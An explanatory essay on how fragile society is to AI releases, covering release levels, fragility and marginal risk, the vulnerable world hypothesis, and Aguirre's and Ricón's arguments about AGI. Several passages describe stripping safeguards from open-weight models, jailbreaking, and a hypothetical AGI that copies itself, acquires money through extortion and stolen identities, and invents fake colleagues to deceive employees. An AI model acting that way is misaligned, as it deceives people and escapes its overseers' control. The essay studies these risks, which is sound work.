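# How Fragile Society Is to Deployed AI, and Whether Releasing a General AI Would Be Hazardous

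## What does it mean for society to be fragile to an AI release?

A company that trains a powerful AI system must decide who else, if anyone, may use it. Some researchers, officials and AI company employees think that widely releasing a sufficiently capable and general system could cause a disaster, because hospitals, power grids and banks would not withstand what people did with it. Others think that societies adapt to new technologies, including AI, and that withholding them also has drawbacks.

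By late 2026 the dispute had reached the developers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that OpenAI had decided against releasing a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic no longer believed the companies' strongest models could be released safely. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the models, so the article is better evidence of what insiders fear than of what a release would do.

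### Models, agents and general AI

A model is a computer program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or code. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by browsing the web, editing files or handing work to other agents. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and setting rules about who gets access.

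General AI, or AGI, is an AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ on how broad, reliable and independent it must be.

### The range of release

A model can be released to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can access the model, to fully open, where anyone can download the weights, code and training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, uses a similar scale with seven steps. Considering use inside the company before any release, and theft of the model, is also useful when debating hazard.

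| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and agents working for them | It can switch the model off |
| Chosen partners | Selected firms, researchers or agencies | It can withdraw access, if the partners never held the weights |
| Paid or free access | Anyone who accepts the terms, through an app or a programming interface | It can block users, add safeguards or close the service |
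| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Almost nothing: it cannot recall copies or impose updates |
| Theft or leak | The thief, and whoever the thief supplies | Almost nothing, and it may not know |

The scale should include internal use because a model can do damage without being released. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to unreleased models.

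The reversible forms of release depend on the developer keeping the weights on machines it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the idea of "structured access", in which the developer offers a capability through its own interface so it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke permission. Revocation can be very fast. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and complying meant disabling both models for every customer.

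No such order could have recalled a model with open weights. Hosting sites can take down the file, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but people who have saved or reposted it keep their copies and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer later finds a defect, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

In practice, these steps are less distinct than a table suggests, because weights can leak. Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that they leaked 12 days later. Meta gave its language model Llama to researchers on request, and it was online for everyone within about a week, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). A programme that gives partners the weights is therefore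 much closer to open release than one that only lets them use the model.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. But a competitor with ordinary access to a model can copy some of its capabilities without the weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six Chinese firms had extracted capabilities from leading American models this way. So even the most revocable kind of release is partly irreversible, because a developer that withdraws access cannot take back what users learned, built or copied while they had it.

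### Shock, exposure and fragility

A shock is an event that strains a system, such as a storm, a bank run or a wave of cyberattacks. Exposure is how much of the system the shock can reach. If every clinic in a town draws on one power line, the town is more exposed to a fault in that line than it would be if the clinics were spread across several. How bad the damage gets once the shock arrives depends on the system's fragility. A system is fragile when its losses grow faster than the size of the shock.

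Suppose a hospital has enough fuel for 48 hours of backup power. One year the grid fails three times, for 24 hours each, and the hospital refills its tank between failures. The generators power the wards throughout, and the only harm is the cost of overtime and fuel. The next year the grid also fails for a total of 72 hours, but all at once. The generators stop after 48 hours, so the ventilators, the monitors and the refrigerators for blood and medicines have no power for the last 24.

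Let L(d) be the number of hours the hospital is without electricity during a power cut of d hours. L(d) is zero up to 48 hours, and d − 48 after that. Three 24-hour cuts give a total of 3 × L(24) = 0, while one 72-hour cut gives L(72) = 24. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, trace fragility to this kind of inequality, in which one shock of size n × z does more damage than n separate shocks of size z. They give the example of a large stone, which hurts more than the same weight in pebbles.

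The spacing of the shocks also matters. Three 24-hour cuts in a row, with no chance to refuel between them, would have the same effect as the 72-hour cut.

Taleb and Douady's formal definition also accounts for variability by measuring how much the expected loss beyond some threshold rises as shocks become more spread out. If every power cut lasts 40 hours, the hospital never goes dark. If half last 20 hours and half last 60, the average is still 40, but half the cuts leave the hospital dark for 12 hours, an average of six hours per cut. With cuts of 10 and 70 hours, the hospital's average time in the dark rises to 11 hours per cut. For anything built to withstand stress up to a limit (they mention bridges, nuclear plants and bank balance sheets), not knowing the range of possible shocks is itself a danger, even when the average is known.

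Suppose an inspector has only the first year's record, which shows three power cuts and no deaths. A hospital with fuel for 25 hours and one with fuel for a month would both have this record, and the inspector could not tell them apart even after a hundred more 24-hour cuts. The inspector can conclude only that the limit is above 24 hours. Anything still standing has coped with small shocks, because small shocks happen all the time. Taleb and Douady put the number of earthquakes below magnitude 2 at close to 8,000 a day, all of them harmless, and no engineer would certify that a building can withstand a magnitude 6 earthquake just because it has survived those.

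Society has likewise come through every AI release so far. That is good evidence about models of roughly the strength already released, used roughly as people have used them, but weak evidence about a much stronger one. The hospital example doesn't show that a general AI would be the 72-hour cut, though; it might be one more 24-hour cut. The example also leaves out that people learn, which favours the optimists. The hospital may buy a second tank after the first bad night. A competent inspector would also check the fuel gauge, which stood at half after each cut. Near misses and stress tests can locate a limit before anyone crosses it, which a count of past disasters cannot do.

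### Resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A second grid connection helps the hospital resist an outage, and its generators help it absorb one. A contract for emergency fuel speeds up its recovery, and it adapts by buying a larger fuel tank the next year. A resilient system can still be fragile in the mathematical sense. The larger tank lets the hospital withstand a longer outage before losses rise steeply, but it doesn't prevent that rise.

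One system's resilience also depends on the resilience of others. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work, so flights continued to run late.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" more narrowly, to mean a society's capacity to adapt, so two writers who disagree about whether a country is "resilient" to AI may just be talking about different things. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) instead separates vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services), coping capacity (the immediate response to a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policy). All three are hard to measure, but the paper gives a sound reason to try. Tests of a model's capabilities have limited power to predict harm,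 because the harm also depends on the society where the model is released. A release that might be a nuisance in a country with practised emergency services and spare equipment could be a catastrophe in a country without them.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. Even a dangerous model can add little if people could already do the same things without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing marginal risk. It concludes that research at the time was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technologies, for threats including cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much more risk open-weight models will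 pose than closed ones.

How much a comparison with existing models should count depends partly on whether the release can be reversed. When OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared them with models already available, including China's DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI counted the added harm more heavily than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publication.

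However, a comparison on the day of release has limits. Users can keep modifying an open model, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this later training can weaken its safety protections further, so the initial comparison does not settle how much harm follows. Small additions also accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and in a fragile system this can go unnoticed. Suppose attackers can already keep the hospital's grid down for 24 hours, and each new model adds five hours. Every developer can truthfully call that a small addition, but the fifth release brings the outage to 49 hours, and the hospital runs out of fuel and loses power. Comparing each model with the last would not reveal this danger, because it depends on how much fuel the hospital has.

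### Harm from use and harm from dependence

People often treat two questions about society's fragility to AI as one: what a released system enables people or agents to do, and what breaks when services that rely on AI fail.

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI use as a chain of five links: development, diffusion (the spread of the capability to users), use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff (use). Someone falls for one, and the criminal gets into confidential files (initial harm). If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the files to a hostile state, people may die (impact). Better-trained staff could break the chain between use and initial harm even if the model is widely available. The chain does not always need a human user, since an AI agent may do the damage itself.

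Dependence on AI can cause harm even without an attacker. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand decisions to AI because it looks cheaper or better than people, until the decisions become too hard for people to check and the institutions need other AI systems to audit them. Such systems might make better decisions than people on average but occasionally make far worse ones, with ruinous results.

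If someone uses an AI agent to bring down the grid, the hospital suffers harm from use. If the hospital lets a model run its pharmacy, allows its paper procedures to lapse, and then loses access to the model, it suffers harm from dependence. Testing before release can help establish whether a model is able to attack a grid, but not how many hospitals will have thrown away their paper forms three years later. Similarly, refusal training provides some protection against the attacker but none against the outage.

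Measures against one harm can worsen the other. Anthropic's understanding was that the government issued the June 2026 order after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The shutdown is reassuring to someone worried about use, because it immediately ended access to a suspect model. To someone worried about dependence, it looks like a shock itself, because every customer who relied on the two models abruptly lost them, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Open weights reverse these reactions, because nobody can withdraw the model from either a criminal or a hospital. However, a hospital that runs its own copy inherits the model's defects and cannot count on the developer to fix them.

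## Why might releasing a general AI be disastrous?

Nobody has released an AI that everyone accepts as general, so the case that releasing one would be disastrous rests more on argument than on a record of harm. The broadest argument is about all technology, and other writers have applied it to AI. A narrower argument is only about AGI and what would happen once anyone could run it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

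The broad argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial), and some are grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful choice.

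Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard did not know this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Even if Szilard had kept quiet, other physicists would have discovered the same method. If governments had closed physics departments and confiscated window panes, some people would still have had what they needed. Sooner or later they would have started destroying cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity.

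The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

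- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime before it happens.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A technology that let each of them destroy a city would be ruinous even if almost all its users were harmless.

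The more damage a technology can do in one use, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Easy access to destruction is one of four ways he thinks a civilisation can be vulnerable.

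| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people or small groups cause it | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that the other side could not answer |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to emissions than the real one |
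| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, and a hidden risk in it ruins them | A physics experiment that turns the planet into exotic matter |

Bostrom lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might make striking first advantageous. A released AGI could arguably fit any row of the table. Criminals might misuse it, states might race to exploit it, companies might each give it slightly too much control, and it might have an unnoticed defect.

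For the first type, the risk depends heavily on how many people have access. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. To see why, suppose that this residual is 10,000 people willing and able to attack, and that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of log 2 ÷ log 10,000, or about 7.5 per cent. Restricting access can do far more than halve the group. If one person in a million was an apocalyptic attacker and a developer gave a dangerous system to 8,000 people chosen at random, the chance of including an attacker would be under 1 per cent, whereas releasing it to everyone would give it to all 8,000 attackers in the world.

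Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident it is false. He also notes that a vulnerability can close. Easy nuclear weapons would stop being a danger once someone found an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that the order of inventions therefore matters, because the same invention creates no vulnerability if the protection comes first. For AI, the date of a release could matter as much as the system released.

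### Many builders of AGI

Asya Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, applied the idea to AGI and described a future in which very many people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this was more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if individuals' computing power grows quickly, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret. In a variant, someone builds a safe AGI first, but it cannot protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

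Training a leading model takes more computing power than individuals or small groups can afford, and if that remains true of AGI, few people will ever build one. But if a developer pays for the training and publishes the weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run the model. Bergal was writing about many people building AGI, but a single open release would produce much the same world.

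### Hanson's and Nielsen's objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's paper when it first circulated, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson had not seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, as many people in technology were then warning. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons on an index of lethality. Nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

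A reader of Hanson's post objected that a thief doesn't pay to develop a weapon or employ the team that built it. The same is true of someone who downloads a model's weights. If Sandberg is right that cost and teamwork have kept heavy weapons away from small groups, then releasing an AGI is worrying because small groups could have it without the money or the team needed to build it.

Hanson's demand for data is a fair response to anyone who thinks the world is already growing more vulnerable, but Bostrom's paper does not claim that. The demand is less effective against the idea that some future invention will be different, because data on past inventions may not show what that one would do. Similarly, a hospital's record of short power cuts does not show how long its generator fuel would last in a longer one.

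Hanson also worried about Bostrom's remedy. Bostrom argues that surviving black balls in general would take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock, and estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despot. Hanson objects that there are also extreme but unlikely scenarios in which too much governance is the disaster, and that nobody knows how to weigh the two, so extreme cases are a poor basis for policy.

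The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), takes the hypothesis more seriously, but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less of a threat to a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials. Nielsen also suggests a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make their own extinction nearly inevitable. He thinks that people lean one way or the other largely because of their training, since physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce violent surprises and economists mostly haven't.

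Nielsen's best example of such a surprise is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and deserts of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen anything burn. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them can set the deserts alight, and the magnesium keeps burning by taking oxygen from the carbon dioxide. The example shows that a civilisation could have a perfect safety record until it learned how to destroy itself. Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry, and the example is not evidence that Earth has a similar undiscovered danger.

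### Aguirre's case against releasing AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, argues specifically about AGI. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, was responding to stated plans. Mark Zuckerberg had declared in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and "open source" it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek had announced a similar intention a year later. Aguirre considers such a release "one of the most irresponsible actions in history". His argument has four main premises:

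1. People will remove the safeguards from any AGI that is widely available.
2. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states will then have expertise that only strong states had before.
3. The AGI will be able to acquire resources, protect itself and multiply, like an invasive species.
4. Nobody will be able to undo the release.

The premise about safeguards has the most evidence behind it. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Aguirre notes that users made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models shortly after each release, and that doing so for Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. Most users would never do this, but one person who does can post the altered copy for everyone else.

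This evidence comes from models with open weights. On a hosted service, users can sometimes trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse (jailbreaking), but the developer can still step in. Aguirre accepts this, but he expects that an AGI would not stay on the developer's machines for long, because someone would leak or steal it, or it would send out its own weights. There is much less evidence for this prediction than for the $200 retraining of Llama 2. He also limits his claim to AI that is "anything like today's", so it would not hold if a safeguard could survive retraining. A developer could try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model would have less to reveal if its refusals were removed. But an AGI that could do a virologist's work could presumably learn much of the missing material from published papers.

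Aguirre compares releasing an AGI to sending America's leading specialists in nuclear technology, virology and computer security to share what they know with North Korea. The same AGI would also advise defenders, but he argues that the United States and its allies would gain little because they already have excellent physicists and virologists, so the release would mainly help their enemies catch up. That may be true of a national laboratory, but a rural hospital or a poor country's health ministry has no such experts and might gain a great deal. Whether defenders as a whole would gain as much as attackers is a separate dispute.

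Attackers also lack things other than expertise. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and criminal gangs don't mostly because they can't get the fissile material, which an AGI cannot supply by explaining physics. Attacks on computers mostly require skill. Biological attacks fall somewhere in between, since they require hands-on practice as well as knowledge. Aguirre also overstates his case when he puts criminals "on equal footing with governments". An AGI would give a gang expertise it had never had before, but a government could run many thousands of copies while the gang ran a few.

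*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that the danger depends on how much power a system gives its user or itself. Even a perfectly obedient AGI could do a great deal of damage on behalf of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. On this view, a developer who proves that its AGI will always obey has still not dealt with misuse, and releasing the AGI to the public makes that problem worse.

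Aguirre compares releasing an AGI to introducing an invasive species. Cane toads, zebra mussels and kudzu vines spread because people brought them to places with few defences against them. He thinks the digital world would have similarly few defences against an AGI, which could open cryptocurrency wallets, earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself on them. It would have a reason to do so, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.

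José Luis Ricón's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022) argues that an AGI might not be able to copy itself so easily. GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, and Ricón expected an AGI to be larger still. Splitting it across thousands of hacked computers would slow it down, because they would have to keep sending each other partial results over the internet. It could therefore only copy itself usefully to big data centres, and the few companies that own most of those have good security. Memory also limits how many copies can run. Ricón estimated that the 1,024 chips he assumed had trained GPT-3 had enough processing power to run 125,000 copies of it at once, but only enough memory for about 90.

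People who reviewed Ricón's draft disagreed. One pointed to a paper that simulated training GPT-3-sized models over the internet and found that it took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long. Another noted that engineers can compress models to fit smaller machines, and Ricón conceded that he would be wrong if compression went far enough. His figure of 90 copies also understates how much work the AI could do, since one copy in memory can handle many tasks at once, as commercial chatbots do.

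A public release weakens Ricón's objection in another way. He pictured an AGI that had to break into other people's computers. After an open release it would not need to, because users would download it and provide the hardware. Most copies would do what their owners told them, but an owner could tell a copy to earn money and expand.

The invasive species on Aguirre's list are hard to eradicate, but none of them has taken over the Earth. The comparison supports the claim that a released AGI would persist, but not his further claim that AGI would replace humans as the planet's dominant beings. That claim relies on AGI repeatedly improving its own design "in a period of years or less". He explains why it would have an incentive to do this but not why it would succeed so quickly. His definition of AGI also changes. The essay opens with systems that do most tasks as well as a human expert, while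 *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his longer work *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as a species of intelligence "with greater capability than that of humans". A system that only equalled human experts would still face billions of people and other AGIs working for them, although people might also gradually hand over control without a contest.

The remaining premise, that a release is permanent, is true of open weights but not of a hosted service, as Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed. Here, too, Aguirre's argument depends on the AGI escaping or leaking. Permanence matters because it rules out the usual way of dealing with mistakes, which is to notice the harm and withdraw the product. It is not a harm in itself, and an AGI that nobody can recall may stop being dangerous if a defence appears.

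Someone who thinks the invasive species comparison is far-fetched can still accept the other three premises, and those are enough for a disaster if the expertise is sufficiently dangerous. Together, the premises make a much stronger case against open weights than against hosted access. Aguirre goes further and concludes that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. If secure hosting is as hopeless as he believes, there is little difference between building an AGI and releasing it.

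### Deployment as an act of aggression

Aguirre also believes that developing AGI should be a collective decision. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), builds on that idea to argue that deploying AGI might be a hostile act, because it would transform the lives of billions of people who had no say. The argument applies even if the AGI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended.

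The argument starts from the claim that people may risk their own lives to get rich, but may not risk everyone else's, even if they promise to share the wealth. The author, who is short-sighted, imagines a stranger drugging him in an alley and performing laser eye surgery on him. He would object even if the surgery went well, because the stranger took away his choice.

An aligned AGI would also carry its makers' values and give those values an enormous advantage over all others. The makers might be an authoritarian state, a company whose committee wrote the rules to suit its profits, an ideologue who is sure they know what is best for everyone, or kind people with blind spots. The author thinks a good outcome for nearly everyone is possible but unlikely, partly because "obey this one man" may be easier to build into a machine than a fair balance of everyone's interests.

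The author predicts from this that religions, institutions and states will see an aligned AGI with foreign values as a threat to their existence. Some of them have nuclear weapons, and fear may lead them to strike before the AGI is ready, even if they are wrong about it.

To show how little support deployment would have, the post describes a developer about to press the button that deploys the AGI. Each of the world's eight billion people is told what will happen, then given a gun and permission to shoot the developer. The author guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person's turn. That may well be true, but the test lets any one person block a change, so hardly any major change could pass it. Under the same test, someone would have shot the inventors of the printing press and the contraceptive pill. The author concedes that the world cannot hold a referendum on every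 invention.

The leading reply under the post similarly argues that this reasoning would condemn industrialisation, or any technology that changes the world. Industrialisation was perhaps in some sense an act of aggression, the commenter writes, but trying to prevent it might have done more harm than good, since technological progress is one of the main reasons people's lives have improved. The commenter also doubts that one set of values would win. Google could build an AGI that does only what Google wants, but a competitor could sell one that does what the customer wants, and customers would choose that. The commenter therefore thinks it would be safer to make sure someone builds the good product than to try to stop everyone from building the bad one.

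The post's author answered that AGI differs from earlier technologies such as guns and factories, which make their owners more powerful but still leave them needing other people's cooperation. A ruler with an army of aligned AGIs would no longer need anyone's consent, because that army could not lose faith in its leaders or mutiny as a human army can. The author proposed developing specialised tools instead, such as systems that predict the shapes of proteins, which help human workers without replacing them.

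Much of the disagreement is about how fast an AGI would improve itself. If one improves so fast that its owner leaves everyone else behind, competitors have no chance to offer an alternative, and other states have good reason to panic. The commenter thought that anyone making the general case for harm would need to argue for such a rapid take-off. The author granted that a slower take-off would be less dramatic, since even enemies do not usually attack a country just because its economy is pulling ahead.

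The commenter's remedy is also hard to reconcile with Aguirre's argument. Competing services would put AGI in more hands, which would stop a single owner from dominating but is exactly what Aguirre fears. Hosted services could partly resolve this conflict, because rival companies could sell access to millions of customers while keeping the weights and enforcing rules on their use. But the companies would then have a great deal of power over everyone else, so neither side would be completely satisfied.

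### A harmful AGI without extraordinary powers

These arguments rely heavily on the AI improving itself, and other well-known scenarios give it self-replicating nanotechnology or the ability to talk anyone into anything. Many people stop listening at that point. Ricón therefore asked how dangerous an AGI would be without any of these powers. The AGI in his essay cannot improve itself much, cannot invent weapons that would baffle a modern engineer, and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. He also assumes that all attempts to make it safe have failed and that someone has told it to make the Earth uninhabitable.

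His AGI can still do any mental task a person can, but a hundred times faster, with perfect recall of all public data and better planning. He compares it to Google if every employee could read the others' thoughts, remember everything and think a hundred times faster than normal. He believes such an entity could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. The essay therefore shows that an AGI could be dangerous without the powers of science fiction, but not that one with ordinary human speed and memory would be.

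An AGI could probably get money easily. In 2021 criminals extorted $11 million from a meat-packing company and $5 million from an American pipeline operator by locking up their computers. An AGI could do the same, or launch cryptocurrencies, since investors had already put large sums into projects whose founders they could not identify. Ricón was less sure how much an AGI would add to the danger online, where criminals and governments already attack computers constantly. Four years later, unreleased AI models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is no longer hard to imagine an AI getting into other people's systems.

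Turning money into physical power would be harder. In one of Ricón's scenarios, the AGI uses a stolen identity to register a company online and hires an assistant to represent it in person. It poses as a brilliant recluse who has inherited a fortune and wants to build robots, and it invents colleagues on the company's chat system so that the real employees do not wonder how so few people get so much done. Eventually the robots can run the factory themselves.

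Ricón identifies a weak point in the plan. Without nanotechnology, an AGI needs either cooperative people or many general-purpose robots. He doubts that anyone could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. All of this takes time and brings in employees, suppliers and visitors, any of whom might notice something odd.

The same dependence would limit its use of biological weapons. Researchers once recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, and reported that the work took no exceptional skill. But an AGI that still relied on people to maintain its power supply would have no reason to kill them all. It could threaten to release a disease, but that would reveal its existence to governments. Ricón thinks releasing a plague would make sense for the AGI only once it could manage without humans.

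Intelligence also would not let an AGI steer history at will. No mind can predict a fair coin, and societies are full of events nearly as hard to foresee. Hitler was a gifted speaker, but he also needed a country that was already angry about the First World War. Ricón doubts that any amount of persuasive skill could have made the Germans of that time devote themselves to making paperclips. He is equally sceptical that an AGI could start a civil war through a long chain of trivial acts.

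What an AGI could achieve depends heavily on its surroundings. Ricón observes that an AGI in seventeenth-century London would have had very little to work with. Today, one could rent computers from companies that hardly know their customers and deal with people who are used to never meeting their colleagues. The risk of releasing an AGI therefore depends partly on things unrelated to the AGI, such as how carefully banks check identities and how well data centres guard their machines.

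For this reason Ricón favours work on making society more resilient, and suspects this may be easier than making every AGI safe. Ivan Vendrov, who commented on a draft, thought that very unlikely, and compared it to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway. Ricón agreed that it is normally cheaper to fix the car. But a manufacturer that fixes its own cars doesn't protect people from someone who deliberately builds a dangerous car or modifies one to be dangerous. And if the world is defenceless enough for a hostile AGI to take over, an obedient AGI could also take it over for its owner.

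## Which capabilities would make a general AI hazardous?

Aguirre and Ricón both warned about AGI, but they had different systems in mind. Ricón's was far faster than any person, while Aguirre's was at first only about as good as a human expert. To decide whether to release a particular model, a developer has to know which abilities each feared harm depends on. Neither description is enough for that decision, because a model may be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and the common definitions of AGI are only a rough guide.

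### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a high bar, because the system has to be broad, better than people and able to work largely alone. But the charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, and its definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. A system could also meet the definition while failing completely at a large minority of jobs.

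Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and helped to coin the term AGI, uses a lower threshold, which he calls "minimal AGI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, this is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. A full AGI could also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Legg would test a candidate on a large set of typical human tasks, then give teams of people full access to the system for months to look for weak points. It would pass only if they found no ordinary task that it could not do. A minimal AGI would not need special expertise, such as the ability to design a virus or break into a bank's computers, because most people cannot do these things.

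The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, accuses Legg of moving the goalposts by requiring only better than typical human performance. Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes Hassabis's "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. The two founders could therefore disagree about whether the same system is an AGI.

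Aguirre, writing in AI Frontiers, suggests thinking of AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", which matches or exceeds human experts at a wide range of tasks while working completely unsupervised. This definition suits his argument, because an AI must act alone to behave like an invasive species. But it excludes systems that give expert answers only when prompted, and a terrorist might find those just as useful.

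Other definitions use a scale. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI from "emerging" to "superhuman", and rated a system's generality separately. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks. Autonomy had its own scale, so a system could count as an AGI without acting on its own.

DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would compare a system's performance on each faculty with that of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The faculties do not cover a system's speed or its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, and Burnell and colleagues want both tested separately. Testing tendencies is important for safety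 because a test of whether a model can make a plan does not reveal whether it would make one against its user's wishes.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives each AI a single score, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Ten abilities, including general knowledge, working memory and hearing, each count for 10 per cent of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

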